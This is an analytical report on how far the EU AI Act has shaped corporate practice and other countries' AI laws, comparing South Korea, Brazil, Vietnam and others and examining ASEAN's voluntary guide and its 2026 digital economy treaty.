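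Whether a company cites the Act is also a poor measure of its conduct. The Foundation's dataset draws on public disclosures and companies' own survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. A company that added a sentence to its annual report can therefore count the same as one that redesigned a product. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), an earlier report from the same project, found that 72% of companies conducted no AI impact assessments, according to Thomson Reuters. In the July analysis, only 12.4% of companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

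*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times about the Foundation's figures, argues that separate systems of AI governance for different markets may prove too complex and legally risky for global companies. That is plausible for board oversight and staff training, which a company usually organises once for everyone, but less so for product features. The same article notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services.

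Researchers would get stronger evidence by applying the comparison with non-members to companies. They would match companies that sell in the EU with similar ones that do not, and check whether the first group had changed its products for customers elsewhere. The Foundation's headline figures do not include that comparison.

### What companies have changed

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 related documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025. It classified 3,463 edits between successive policy versions and found that the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Mistral, a French company, was the only developer to name the Act, and did so in a supplementary document.

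The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, had left far more traces in developers' privacy policies. Five developers, including China's DeepSeek, identified a "data controller", which is a GDPR term, and several had replaced "personal information" with the GDPR's "personal data". But some developers reserve the law's substantive protections for Europeans. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and in February 2025 xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into an addendum. Websites are similarly mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users the GDPR's rights both to erase their data and to take it elsewhere.

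The privacy study probably understates the Act's influence. Companies are more likely to explain how they follow the Act in technical documents than in privacy policies, and the study's data collection ended in the month when the duties for general-purpose models began. Some developers had also started to replace the names of laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", which a count of mentions would miss.

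The same study suggests that enforcement changes companies' documents more than a law's existence does. OpenAI expanded its explanation of its legal grounds for using data a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish data protection regulator took X to court over the use of Europeans' data to train xAI's Grok model. Tao and colleagues treat these links as correlations, and companies also edited their policies when they launched products. No regulator could take comparable action under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and before then some developers had met the duty to summarise their training data with only a paragraph or two, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. If enforcement improves these summaries, readers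 outside Europe will benefit too, because a company can hardly restrict a published document to Europe.

Product features are much easier to confine to one region. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024 but kept them off European iPhones until April 2025, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software release, although Europeans would get it on Macs and Vision headsets.

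Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, and says regulators rejected all of Apple's proposals for supporting rival assistants. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, replied that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards.

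This dispute shows that a global company can withhold a major AI feature from one region, and even from some devices within it, though it isn't direct evidence about the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected much of the Digital Markets Act to have little effect on companies' products outside the EU, because separate versions would often be cheap to make and the restricted practices are valuable to companies. Apple's decisions fit that forecast. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems affect more of how a developer builds a system, so companies may find it harder to limit the changes to Europe.

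### The delay and early compliance

The delay gives companies that have not started preparing much less reason to begin. The hiring-software company in the example does not need an EU version until December 2027, so for now it is cheapest to sell the old product everywhere. If it complied today, it would also be designing for mostly unfinished standards.

The amended Act's exemption for existing products weakens the incentive further. A high-risk system placed on the EU market before the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, which gives companies a reason to release early instead of complying early. Many AI products may lose the exemption because they are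 updated often, and providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. If so, companies may reasonably expect another postponement, and those that spent heavily to be ready by August 2026 have gained little over rivals that waited. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* could support a more favourable reading, because it argues that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist" governance better than Bradford's theory. Under that approach, authorities set provisional rules and revise them as they learn what works, so an early amendment would be normal.

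Companies still face some pressure to comply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns them not to treat the amendment as a broad pause. Lawmakers did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and they strengthened the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces those duties. The Office now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI within the largest online platforms. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company defies its orders.

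The delay therefore has the least effect on large model developers, most of which are American, and the most on companies that sell specialised high-risk software, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest company effect. It also makes the Foundation's figures harder to interpret, because companies probably wrote many of those disclosures when they expected the high-risk duties to start in August 2026. If fewer companies outside the EU cite the Act in the next round of data, that would suggest many were preparing for a deadline rather than adopting the EU's rules as their own.

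## The EU AI Act and other countries' laws

Governments can also copy the AI Act into their own law, which is the legislative form of the Brussels effect. A country that does so extends the rules to firms with no European customers, and it can keep enforcing them even if the EU postpones its own rules.

By December 2026 at least five countries outside the EU had a general AI law in force: Japan, Kazakhstan, Peru, South Korea and Vietnam. Brazil had a bill in the lower house of its Congress. Canada's bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister prorogued Parliament. Norway is taking the AI Act itself into national law, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe. But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, whose members accept most of the EU's single-market rules, so this is much closer to legal obligation than to imitation.

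| | Status | Risk tiers and bans | Duties on high-risk systems | Duties on large models | Highest fine | Enforcing body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force, in stages to 2028 | Four levels; nine bans | Conformity assessment before sale, risk management, human oversight | Safety duties, normally from 10²⁵ training operations | €35 million or 7% of world turnover | National authorities and the AI Office |
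| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | "High-impact" AI and the rest; no bans | Risk management, explanations, human oversight, records | Safety duties from 10²⁶ training operations | ₩30 million (about €21,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Kazakhstan | In force since January 2026 | Three levels; bans include social scoring | Risk management, documentation | None specific | Small, under the administrative code | Ministry for AI and digital development |
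| Japan | In force since 2025 | None | None; companies should cooperate with the government | None | None | A headquarters led by the prime minister |
| Brazil | Bill; passed the Senate in December 2024 | Excessive, high and other risk; bans on the first | Impact assessment, human oversight, records | Extra duties for models that pose systemic risk | R$50 million (about €8 million) | Data protection authority, with sector regulators |
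| Canada | Bill of 2022; died in January 2025 | "High-impact" AI and the rest; no list of bans | Assess and reduce risks, monitor, publish a description | Proposed in amendments of 2023 | C$25 million or 5% of world revenue | A commissioner under the industry minister |
| Peru | Law of 2023; detailed rules in force since January 2026 | Prohibited, high and acceptable risk | Transparency, human oversight | None specific | None specific to AI | The government's digital secretariat |

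None of the other six governments adopted the conformity assessment that the EU requires before a high-risk system goes on sale, and only Canada planned fines on a scale similar to the EU's. Among the laws in force, Kazakhstan's and Peru's are closest in structure to the EU's, but they also differ from it. For example, the EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while Kazakhstan bans it wherever the person has not consented.

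Peru's law dates from July 2023, a year before the EU published its final text, so Peru's lawmakers could have copied only a draft. CEPA says that Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's, plus seventeen bills, and that analysts doubt anyone there has the power to enforce the laws.

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the law professor Kyoungjin Choi writes that the Act combined 19 bills and that its drafters referred to the EU's Act and to other international discussions. The legislation began in the previous Assembly, whose term ended in May 2024, so Korean legislators were working on it while the EU was still finishing its own law.

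Korea's list of regulated AI uses looks similar to the EU's. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, a partial English translation of the Korean law by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the areas in which AI counts as "high-impact". They include hiring and loan decisions, school assessment, medical devices, energy, drinking water and police use of biometric data. Nearly all of these appear on the EU's lists of high-risk uses. Korea adds nuclear facilities but, unlike the EU, has no headings for border control or the courts.

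South Korea's law also imposes duties similar to the EU's. Operators of high-impact AI must meaningfully explain its results, summarise the training data, arrange human supervision and keep records, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The law covers foreign firms whose AI affects Korean users, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains.

The Korean definition of an AI system seems to come from the OECD. In CSET's translation, AI systems infer "predictions, recommendations, and decisions" that affect "the real and virtual environment". Like the OECD's 2019 definition, the Korean one omits "content" and uses "real" rather than "physical". The translators may have chosen "real" themselves, but they are unlikely to have left out "content". The Korean definition also mentions adaptability, which only the later OECD and EU texts do, so the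 drafters probably combined an older OECD version with a later one.

Korea's threshold for large models matches American texts rather than European or OECD ones. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the International Trade Administration's guide for American exporters, Korea's extra safety duties apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic done during training) that also use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so it covers fewer developers. The same number appears in President Biden's 2023 order on AI and in California's later law. A shared round number is weaker evidence of borrowing than shared wording, but it suggests that Korean officials were also looking at the United States.

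The term "high-impact" in the Korean law has at least two possible origins. Sun Gyoo Kang finds articles in the law that resemble both the EU's Act and Canada's bill, and the Canadian bill also used "high-impact". Lee Hae-min, the legislator who proposed the Korean term, explained it differently in The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI'*. Lee said that "high-risk" and "high-impact" cover nearly the same industries, but that regulating impact also protects people who never use the system, such as a celebrity whose voice a company used to train a voice model. Lee called "high-impact" a more developed version of the same idea, which implies that the EU's category was the starting point.

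South Korean legislators dropped most of what would make the law costly to break. They included no bans, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) lists several in the EU law. Companies need only "make efforts" to assess how high-impact AI affects fundamental rights. Outside certification is optional, according to CEPA. The EU's highest fixed fine is more than 1,600 times Korea's, and the Korean ministry has generally suspended fines and investigations for at least a year. Official documents describe the intended effect as identical to a "regulatory moratorium", according to *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

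Delays to the EU's law may have contributed to the suspension. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% did not feel ready to comply. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, attributes the grace period partly to requests from business and partly to the EU's delays. Korea's high-impact duties are still formally in force, however, while the EU's high-risk duties are not.

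Koreans disagree about how much their AI law draws on the EU's. The Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* called the Korean law "modeled after" the EU's, but the article was reporting on experts who wanted to weaken the law, and the comparison helped their case. According to the same newspaper's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*, a professor presented the EU's Act at a meeting the science ministry held before the vote, and participants then argued that Korea needed a separate framework because it has its own AI industry.

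Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, in *Korea's New AI Law*, deny that the law derives from the EU's, and point out that Korea had regulated quickly before, passing the world's first cloud computing act in 2015. A commentator in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation on the map* also sees no Brussels effect, because the law deals with immediate local concerns such as the labelling of AI-generated content. This argument is weak, since the EU requires such labels too.

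The wording of Korea's law and its legislators' accounts suggest that the EU was the main source for the category of regulated uses and the duties attached to it. But Korea's reasons for passing the law were largely domestic, and lawmakers say 80–90% of it promotes industry. Japan, another OECD member with large exports to Europe, chose to have no risk tiers.

### Brazil

Brazil's bill, which has been in Congress since May 2023, is closer to the EU's Act than Korea's law is. A commission of jurists appointed by the Senate drafted it, and their report of more than 900 pages surveyed AI regulation in over 30 OECD countries, so the drafters openly worked from more than one foreign model. As in Peru's case, the EU's text was still unfinished when the bill appeared. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position the following month.

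Brazil's bill sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk, and it would ban systems in the top group, including social scoring by public authorities and manipulation that harms people. It would also put extra duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, an EU category. The drafters took much less from the part of the EU Act that treats AI as a product. They chose to require impact assessments instead of the EU's conformity assessments, and gave the leading role to the data protection authority. People affected by a high-risk system would be able to demand an explanation, contest a decision and ask for human review.

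According to Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, the bill would also require AI developers to pay rights holders. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models adopt a copyright policy, but it does not oblige them to pay anyone.

Industry lobbying weakened some high-risk provisions before Brazil's Senate approved the bill in December 2024, according to CEPA. For example, senators removed systems that recommend social media posts from the high-risk list. As of early November 2026, the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on the bill. In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and that it could advance only after talks with the Senate, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according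 to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026). By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026).

Brazil's experience suggests that the EU AI Act's influence does not depend mainly on the quality of its ideas. Brazilian legislators understood the Act's model, adapted it with some care and got a bill through one house. But more than three and a half years after the bill appeared, no company in Brazil has a duty under it.

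### Few copies or many partial ones

CEPA concludes that the AI Act has inspired few imitators, naming only Canada and Brazil as countries drafting similar frameworks. It gives several reasons. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin argues that foreign legislatures would find the Act hard to reuse because it is a patchwork of product audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes. The EU acted before the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe had finished their own work. The Act also puts heavy costs on companies before launch, whereas Britain and Japan let them release a product and then monitor it.

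CEPA's count is out of date because it omits Kazakhstan and Vietnam, which both now have laws that grade AI by risk. It also includes only frameworks that resemble the whole Act, so it would miss a country that copied the EU's list of high-risk uses but wrote its own penalties. But CEPA is right about which parts other countries have not adopted. Governments have mostly taken the Act's categories and left out whatever would cost companies a lot of money.

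The theory of experimentalist governance in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* fits the Korean case well. Under this theory, regulators in different countries watch one another, copy the practices that seem to suit them, and converge only where a policy proves effective. The EU would then learn from other governments about as much as they learn from it.

Almost any outcome fits the theory, because it allows for both convergence and lasting differences. It also assumes that regulators can see results, but there are hardly any yet. The EU's high-risk duties have not taken effect, and Korea has barely begun to investigate companies. So far governments have been copying one another's untested drafts. Korea's grace period is perhaps the best example of learning from experience, and that lesson was about how hard the rules are to implement.

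Marco Almada and Anca Radu, whose work the same article summarises, worry more that other countries will copy the Act than that they won't. The EU wanted to protect fundamental rights but used the methods of product safety law, which work best when a regulator can estimate how likely an accident is and how severe it would be. A system that slightly disadvantages thousands of job applicants from one group may pass such a test, because no single applicant suffers much. Countries that copy the Act would copy this weakness, and could appear to offer European protection while providing little of it.

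*Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank the Elcano Royal Institute, examined nine ways people could deliberately use AI to cause harm. It found that the Act leaves four of them almost unregulated, including biological weapons and autonomous weapons, partly covers another four, and deals extensively only with state surveillance. Inside the EU, other laws fill many of these gaps, but a country that copied only the AI Act would not get those laws.

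The evidence from Korea and Brazil casts doubt on both criticisms, which assume that countries copy the Act without considering the laws around it. Neither country adopted the product safety procedure that Almada and Radu object to, and Brazil's bill gives rights directly to the people affected. Korea also has other laws to fall back on. Its AI Basic Act would do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake beyond requiring a label, but the person who made the image faces up to five years in prison under a separate law on sexual violence. The EU itself closed one of the gaps Elcano identified when it banned AI systems that produce such images. The criticisms apply better to Peru, if the doubts about its enforcement are right.

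### Why the privacy law spread further

People who expected the AI Act to spread usually had in mind the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. It influenced many other laws, including California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's data protection law, partly because it gives governments an incentive to copy it.

The GDPR limits transfers of Europeans' personal data to other countries. Companies can send data freely to a country if the European Commission issues an adequacy decision, which means it has found the country's protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without one, firms generally have to rely on special contracts or other safeguards for each transfer. Japan already had a privacy law, but it had to add supplementary rules for data from Europe before the Commission would approve it. One study found that adequacy raised digital trade by up to 14%, according to *How the Brussels Effect Hinders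 Innovation in the Global South* by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology.

The AI Act offers governments no such reward. Once the high-risk duties start, a firm in São Paulo that sells hiring software to employers in Portugal will have to meet the EU's requirements in full, whether Brazil has a strict AI law, a weak one or none. The Act does let the EU make agreements under which foreign bodies can carry out conformity assessments, but those agreements only affect who does the assessing. Passing a copy of the Act therefore doesn't reduce what a country's exporters must do to sell in the EU. At most, firms that already comply for Europe might lobby for the same rules at home.

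There are two other reasons for caution about the comparison. Privacy was a familiar problem with established law behind it, whereas regulators still disagree about the main risks of AI. The GDPR also built on an earlier directive, under which the EU had been issuing adequacy decisions for years, including one for Argentina in 2003. Two years after publication, the privacy rules might not have looked very influential either.

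ITIF calls this process "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the EU uses access to its market to push poorer countries into adopting rules they had no part in writing and cannot afford to enforce. Countries that adopt GDPR-style laws also often don't receive an adequacy decision in return. Of the 16 decisions ITIF counted, only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, went to countries in the Global South, while India, Kenya and South Africa had all adopted such laws without receiving one. Brazil passed its law in 2018, but the Commission did not publish a draft decision for it until September 2025.

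ITIF's complaint about unequal treatment is well supported, but its evidence on economic harm is weaker. It cites a study in which restrictions on data flows reduced South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. That study doesn't measure the cost of AI rules. The GDPR took effect only in 2018, and the study also covered China and Russia, which were not following the EU's lead. The survey of Korean start-ups is more relevant because it suggests that even a light law worries small firms. But it shows only that firms felt unprepared a month before the law started, not that they lost money because of it.

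The poorer countries that have copied parts of the AI Act have avoided its most expensive requirements, which is roughly what ITIF recommends. ITIF also recommends that they shape AI rules through regional cooperation.

### Did a regional body carry the rules?

Latin America's regional bodies had little AI law to spread. The main regional text is the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, in which more than 20 governments endorsed human-centred, transparent and accountable AI. It has no risk tiers or bans for legislators to copy. When it was signed, Peru's AI law was already three months old and Brazil's bill five months old. Guatemala also signed the declaration but has not since passed an AI law.

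Brazil and Peru more likely drew directly on the European texts. The EU has direct contact with the region through a regular digital dialogue with Brazil and a submarine cable, finished in 2021, that connects European and Latin American research networks. ITIF suspects that such trade and investment encourage governments to copy EU rules, but it offers no comparison with countries that receive less of either.

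Kenya did something similar with privacy. Its 2019 data protection law drew heavily on the EU's GDPR rather than on the African Union's existing convention on the subject.

South Korea, Kazakhstan and Brazil are not in any bloc with the EU, and each decided separately what to take from its law. The AI Act's influence on them is not regional diffusion in the ordinary sense, in which a norm passes between neighbours through an organisation they share. It is not global diffusion either, because most states had no say in the text. The Act's influence abroad is little evidence of what ASEAN or the African Union could do, since neither has the EU's market or its power to bind companies.

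## ASEAN: a voluntary guide, then a binding digital pact

ASEAN cannot bind companies, so it can spread AI rules only through its members' governments. The members endorsed a voluntary guide on AI in February 2024 and signed a binding treaty on the digital economy in November 2026. The treaty covers AI but appears to create no firm duties on it. Vietnam, the first member with a general AI law, took the law's basic design from the EU.

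### Why ASEAN starts with guides

The ASEAN Charter, in force since 2008, requires decisions to be based on consultation and consensus, so one determined member can block a common rule. It also commits members not to interfere in each other's internal affairs. Both principles favour guides over laws. Governments can accept a voluntary text as long as nobody objects strongly, and a government that later ignores it can expect little public criticism from its neighbours. Another Lowy Institute essay argues that this approach has advantages, because members have little in common politically or economically and the poorer ones need time to catch up. But it warns that ASEAN has limited powers of enforcement, and that members may drift towards European, American or Chinese models.

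ASEAN's members differ widely in AI policy, data protection and internet access. Before ASEAN issued its guide, six of its ten members at the time had some form of AI strategy, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, a survey from February 2026. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste still had no personal data protection law in force, and only about a third of Timor-Leste's people used the internet in 2023. A regional law on high-risk AI would have to work in these countries as well as in Singapore.

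EU officials toured Asia in 2023 to persuade governments to adopt rules like the EU's, including disclosure of AI-generated content. They had little success in Southeast Asia, according to *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Business. By October, ASEAN was circulating a confidential draft of its AI guide to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and the draft did not ban any kind of AI. Senior officials in three member states thought the EU had pushed for regulation before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits, and one of them said, "We still want innovation."

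A European Commission spokesperson said the EU wanted similar principles rather than full harmonisation. By that modest standard it had some success, because ASEAN's drafters consulted the EU's voluntary 2019 ethics guidelines, though not the AI Act.

### The guide and its sources

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024, as Fong (2025) notes in *From Paper to Practice*. The guide's seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. The guide covers "traditional" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or predict who will repay a loan, and excludes military uses.

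Most of the guide is practical advice for companies. A company first decides who is responsible for AI. It then fills in a risk assessment template, and the result determines how closely people should supervise the system. For the riskiest uses, a person makes the final decision. For others, a person monitors the system and can step in, or the system runs alone. For example, a shop might let software choose which products to recommend, while a hospital would have a doctor confirm every diagnosis.

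ASEAN (2024) encourages national authorities to refer to the guide when they write policy, but states that it does not replace any existing or future law. Its five recommendations to governments cover skills, start-ups, research, testing tools and public awareness, and none calls for legislation. Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's secretary-general, nevertheless described the guide as a "baseline standard" for the region (Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*).

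The guide names the OECD's principles and UNESCO's Recommendation among its sources, and its wording supports this. Its definition of an AI system covers "predictions, recommendations or decisions" but not content, refers to "real and/or virtual environments" and describes systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". All three features appear in the OECD's 2019 definition, which the OECD had replaced three months before ASEAN's ministers met. The guide's separate definition of "artificial intelligence" is almost word for word the one in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, published in January 2023. IBM had welcomed the draft guide's closeness to that framework.

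Singapore was probably the guide's largest single source. The law firm Linklaters found that the guide shares the same core components as Singapore's 2020 Model AI Governance Framework (*Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*). Two of the guide's six case studies describe Singapore government bodies, and the guide recommends Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify. It thus gave ASEAN's nine other governments a version of Singapore's framework, along with principles from the OECD and UNESCO.

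The digital ministers approved a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. It is written for policymakers rather than companies and covers risks such as deepfakes, false answers and copyright infringement. Its recommendations fall into nine areas, including incident reporting, testing and ways to trace where content came from. ASEAN (2025) leaves the risks of the most advanced models for "future consideration", on the grounds that they are not yet widespread in the region. This is a weak reason to wait, because such models reach the region over the internet, whoever builds them.

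On 26 October 2025, at their summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). The network is voluntary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. CADE describes it as supporting existing ASEAN groups by pooling expertise and promoting good practice. In January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister announced that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026).

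### What the digital pact binds

The Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is a treaty, so it could have turned some of this guidance into law. Negotiations began in September 2023 and reached what ASEAN (2025) called "substantial conclusion" in October 2025, after fourteen rounds. Officials settled the last issues in May 2026 (ASEAN, 2026), and ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November. According to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026), it is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce.

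Singapore's trade ministry says DEFA establishes common rules on subjects that include AI, but two analyses from before the signing suggest that its AI provisions are much weaker than that. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* places AI under "cooperation on emerging technologies", one of the agreement's nine pillars. JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, found that these provisions set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice but contain no binding obligations. It expected the work to focus on building skills and institutions, because most members have no AI regulation to align. Negotiators had largely finished the AI provisions by October 2025, so the text probably changed little before the signing.

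Negotiators settled the AI provisions early because they were among the least sensitive. Data flows, privacy and digital payments took longer because they touched existing laws. DEFA contains at least one firm commitment, a ban on import duties on digital transmissions, according to WiredGov. A member that taxed software downloads at the border would therefore break the agreement, while one with no AI safety rules apparently would not.

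DEFA binds governments and will affect companies through national law. Singapore's trade ministry says the agreement takes effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. But members also have to approve it at home, and a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines must ratify it. The Canadian foundation expected ratification within 180 days. These accounts are consistent if governments are meant to ratify within those 180 days, but a member that misses the deadline may not be bound at the start.

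Members will also move at different speeds under an approach called "ASEAN Minus X", in which states that are ready go ahead with a commitment and the rest join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, gave the example of a few countries agreeing to allow data flows in one sector, with safeguards for privacy and national security. The foundation expects this flexibility, along with coordination between regulators, to matter more than formal dispute settlement. ASEAN has long had a formal procedure for economic disputes, but its members are not known to have used it.

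ASEAN's members will therefore accept binding rules when they expect to gain from them. In GovInsider's *ASEAN’s digital economy framework to cement regional integration*, Satvinder Singh, ASEAN's deputy secretary-general for economic affairs, says that resistance to DEFA receded once ministers and leaders saw the numbers. The gains from a common AI safety rule are harder to quantify, and some members would have to create a regulator before they could enforce one. In September 2026, two months before DEFA's signing, ASEAN's economic officials were still calling for a common policy on responsible AI, according to VOV's *DEFA sắp được ký kết* (2026).

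### Vietnam's law

Vietnam adopted Southeast Asia's first comprehensive AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law is much closer to the EU's AI Act than to ASEAN's guide.

| | ASEAN guide | EU AI Act | Vietnam's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, in stages to 2028 | Binding since March 2026 |
| How it grades risk | Organisations rate their own systems with a template | Four levels, mainly by use | High, medium or low, by likely impact |
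| Bans | None | Nine, as the top risk level | Outside the risk levels, which cover only lawful systems |
| Check before use | Self-assessment | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Certification for some systems |
| Foreign suppliers | No specific duties | Same duties as EU suppliers, plus a representative in the EU for high-risk systems | A local contact point for high-risk systems, plus an office or representative if the system needs certification |
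| Systems already in use | No deadline | High-risk systems mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly | 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance |

Vietnam requires certification before use for some systems, a version of the EU's conformity assessment, which South Korea, Brazil and Kazakhstan all left out. This is the most telling similarity between Vietnam's rules and the EU's. Their rules for foreign suppliers are also close.

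Fulcrum's survey finds that Vietnam's lawmakers drew on the EU AI Act and on the South Korean and Japanese models, which put more weight on promoting the industry, and adapted all three to domestic priorities. The EU mostly decides whether a system is high-risk by looking at what it is for, whereas Vietnam looks at the effect it could have. Vietnam's approach could in principle cover a harmful use that nobody had thought to list, but it leaves companies less certain about whether they are covered.

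Two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Vietnam's government for an 18-month moratorium, saying companies needed more time to comply. The law started on schedule. A full moratorium would have lasted until about September 2027, when existing systems in hospitals, schools and banks have to comply anyway, so it would mainly have affected new systems and existing ones in other sectors.

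Vietnam's timetable is now ahead of the EU's. If both keep to their dates, and if Vietnam treats exam-marking software as high-risk, a school in Hanoi will need a compliant system three months before the EU's duties for such software begin. Vietnam may still run late, as the EU did, because it left much of the enforcement detail for later and planned to appoint its regulators during 2026.

Kashyap accepts that extra time can be reasonable, but argues that governments should attach conditions. A hospital could already ask its supplier for test results and run its own tests on local patients' records. Local tests matter in Southeast Asia because suppliers mostly test their models in Europe or the United States, and a model that does well on English data may misread medical notes in Thai. A regulator in Hanoi may struggle to enforce rules against a foreign developer, but it can hold a Vietnamese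 hospital responsible for the system it chose.

### What the other large members did

Singapore relies on guidance backed by supervision. In 2024, its central bank reviewed how banks manage AI and published good practices. It cannot fine a bank for departing from the practices, but it can take them into account when it inspects the bank. Malaysia has voluntary guidelines, and its digital minister told Parliament in October 2026 that an AI Governance Bill would come early in 2027 to complement existing sector-specific laws.

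Indonesia has prepared two presidential regulations, one with an AI roadmap and one on ethics. Officials expected the president to sign them early in 2026, but they were still unsigned in September. Thai officials began drafting a law in 2023 using the EU's AI Act as a template, then made little progress for two years. The agency in charge later explained that the draft needed refining to suit local circumstances. The current version leaves each sector's regulator to decide which uses are high-risk.

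In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said his country wanted ASEAN to adopt a framework similar to its own draft legislation and could pursue this when it chaired the bloc in 2026, according to DW's *AI regulations*. As chair, the Philippines could set the agenda but still needed every other member's consent. It hosted the signing of a binding agreement that year, but the agreement's AI provisions are about cooperation.

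### Offers from outside the region

In March 2025 the EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals in the region, proposed wording for DEFA. Its models included the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore, New Zealand and Chile started, and the trans-Pacific trade pact known as the CPTPP. Even a European lobby was therefore promoting clauses from Pacific agreements. Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam belong to the CPTPP, but its digital chapter predates generative AI and has no specific rules on AI.

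China's upgraded trade agreement with ASEAN, signed in October 2025, has a chapter on the digital economy and new initiatives on AI. According to Fulcrum, China's proposals for governing AI have gained less support in the region than the OECD's or the EU's, perhaps because governments there are wary of being drawn into China's rivalry with the United States. But Chinese AI models are cheap and open for others to adapt, and their share of worldwide usage rose from 13% to about 30% during 2025. In May 2025, Malaysia announced that its national AI system used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

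The United States works mainly through supply chains and tariffs. The Philippines joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, minerals and AI infrastructure, in 2026. Malaysia signed a trade agreement in October 2025 under which it risked a return to a 24% American tariff if it formed preferential economic ties with a country that threatened essential US interests.

These offers have more influence on which technology Southeast Asian countries buy than on how they regulate it. The choice of supplier can still affect safety, because a government that builds on a foreign model depends on the developer's testing unless it can test the model itself.

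### How far the guide reached

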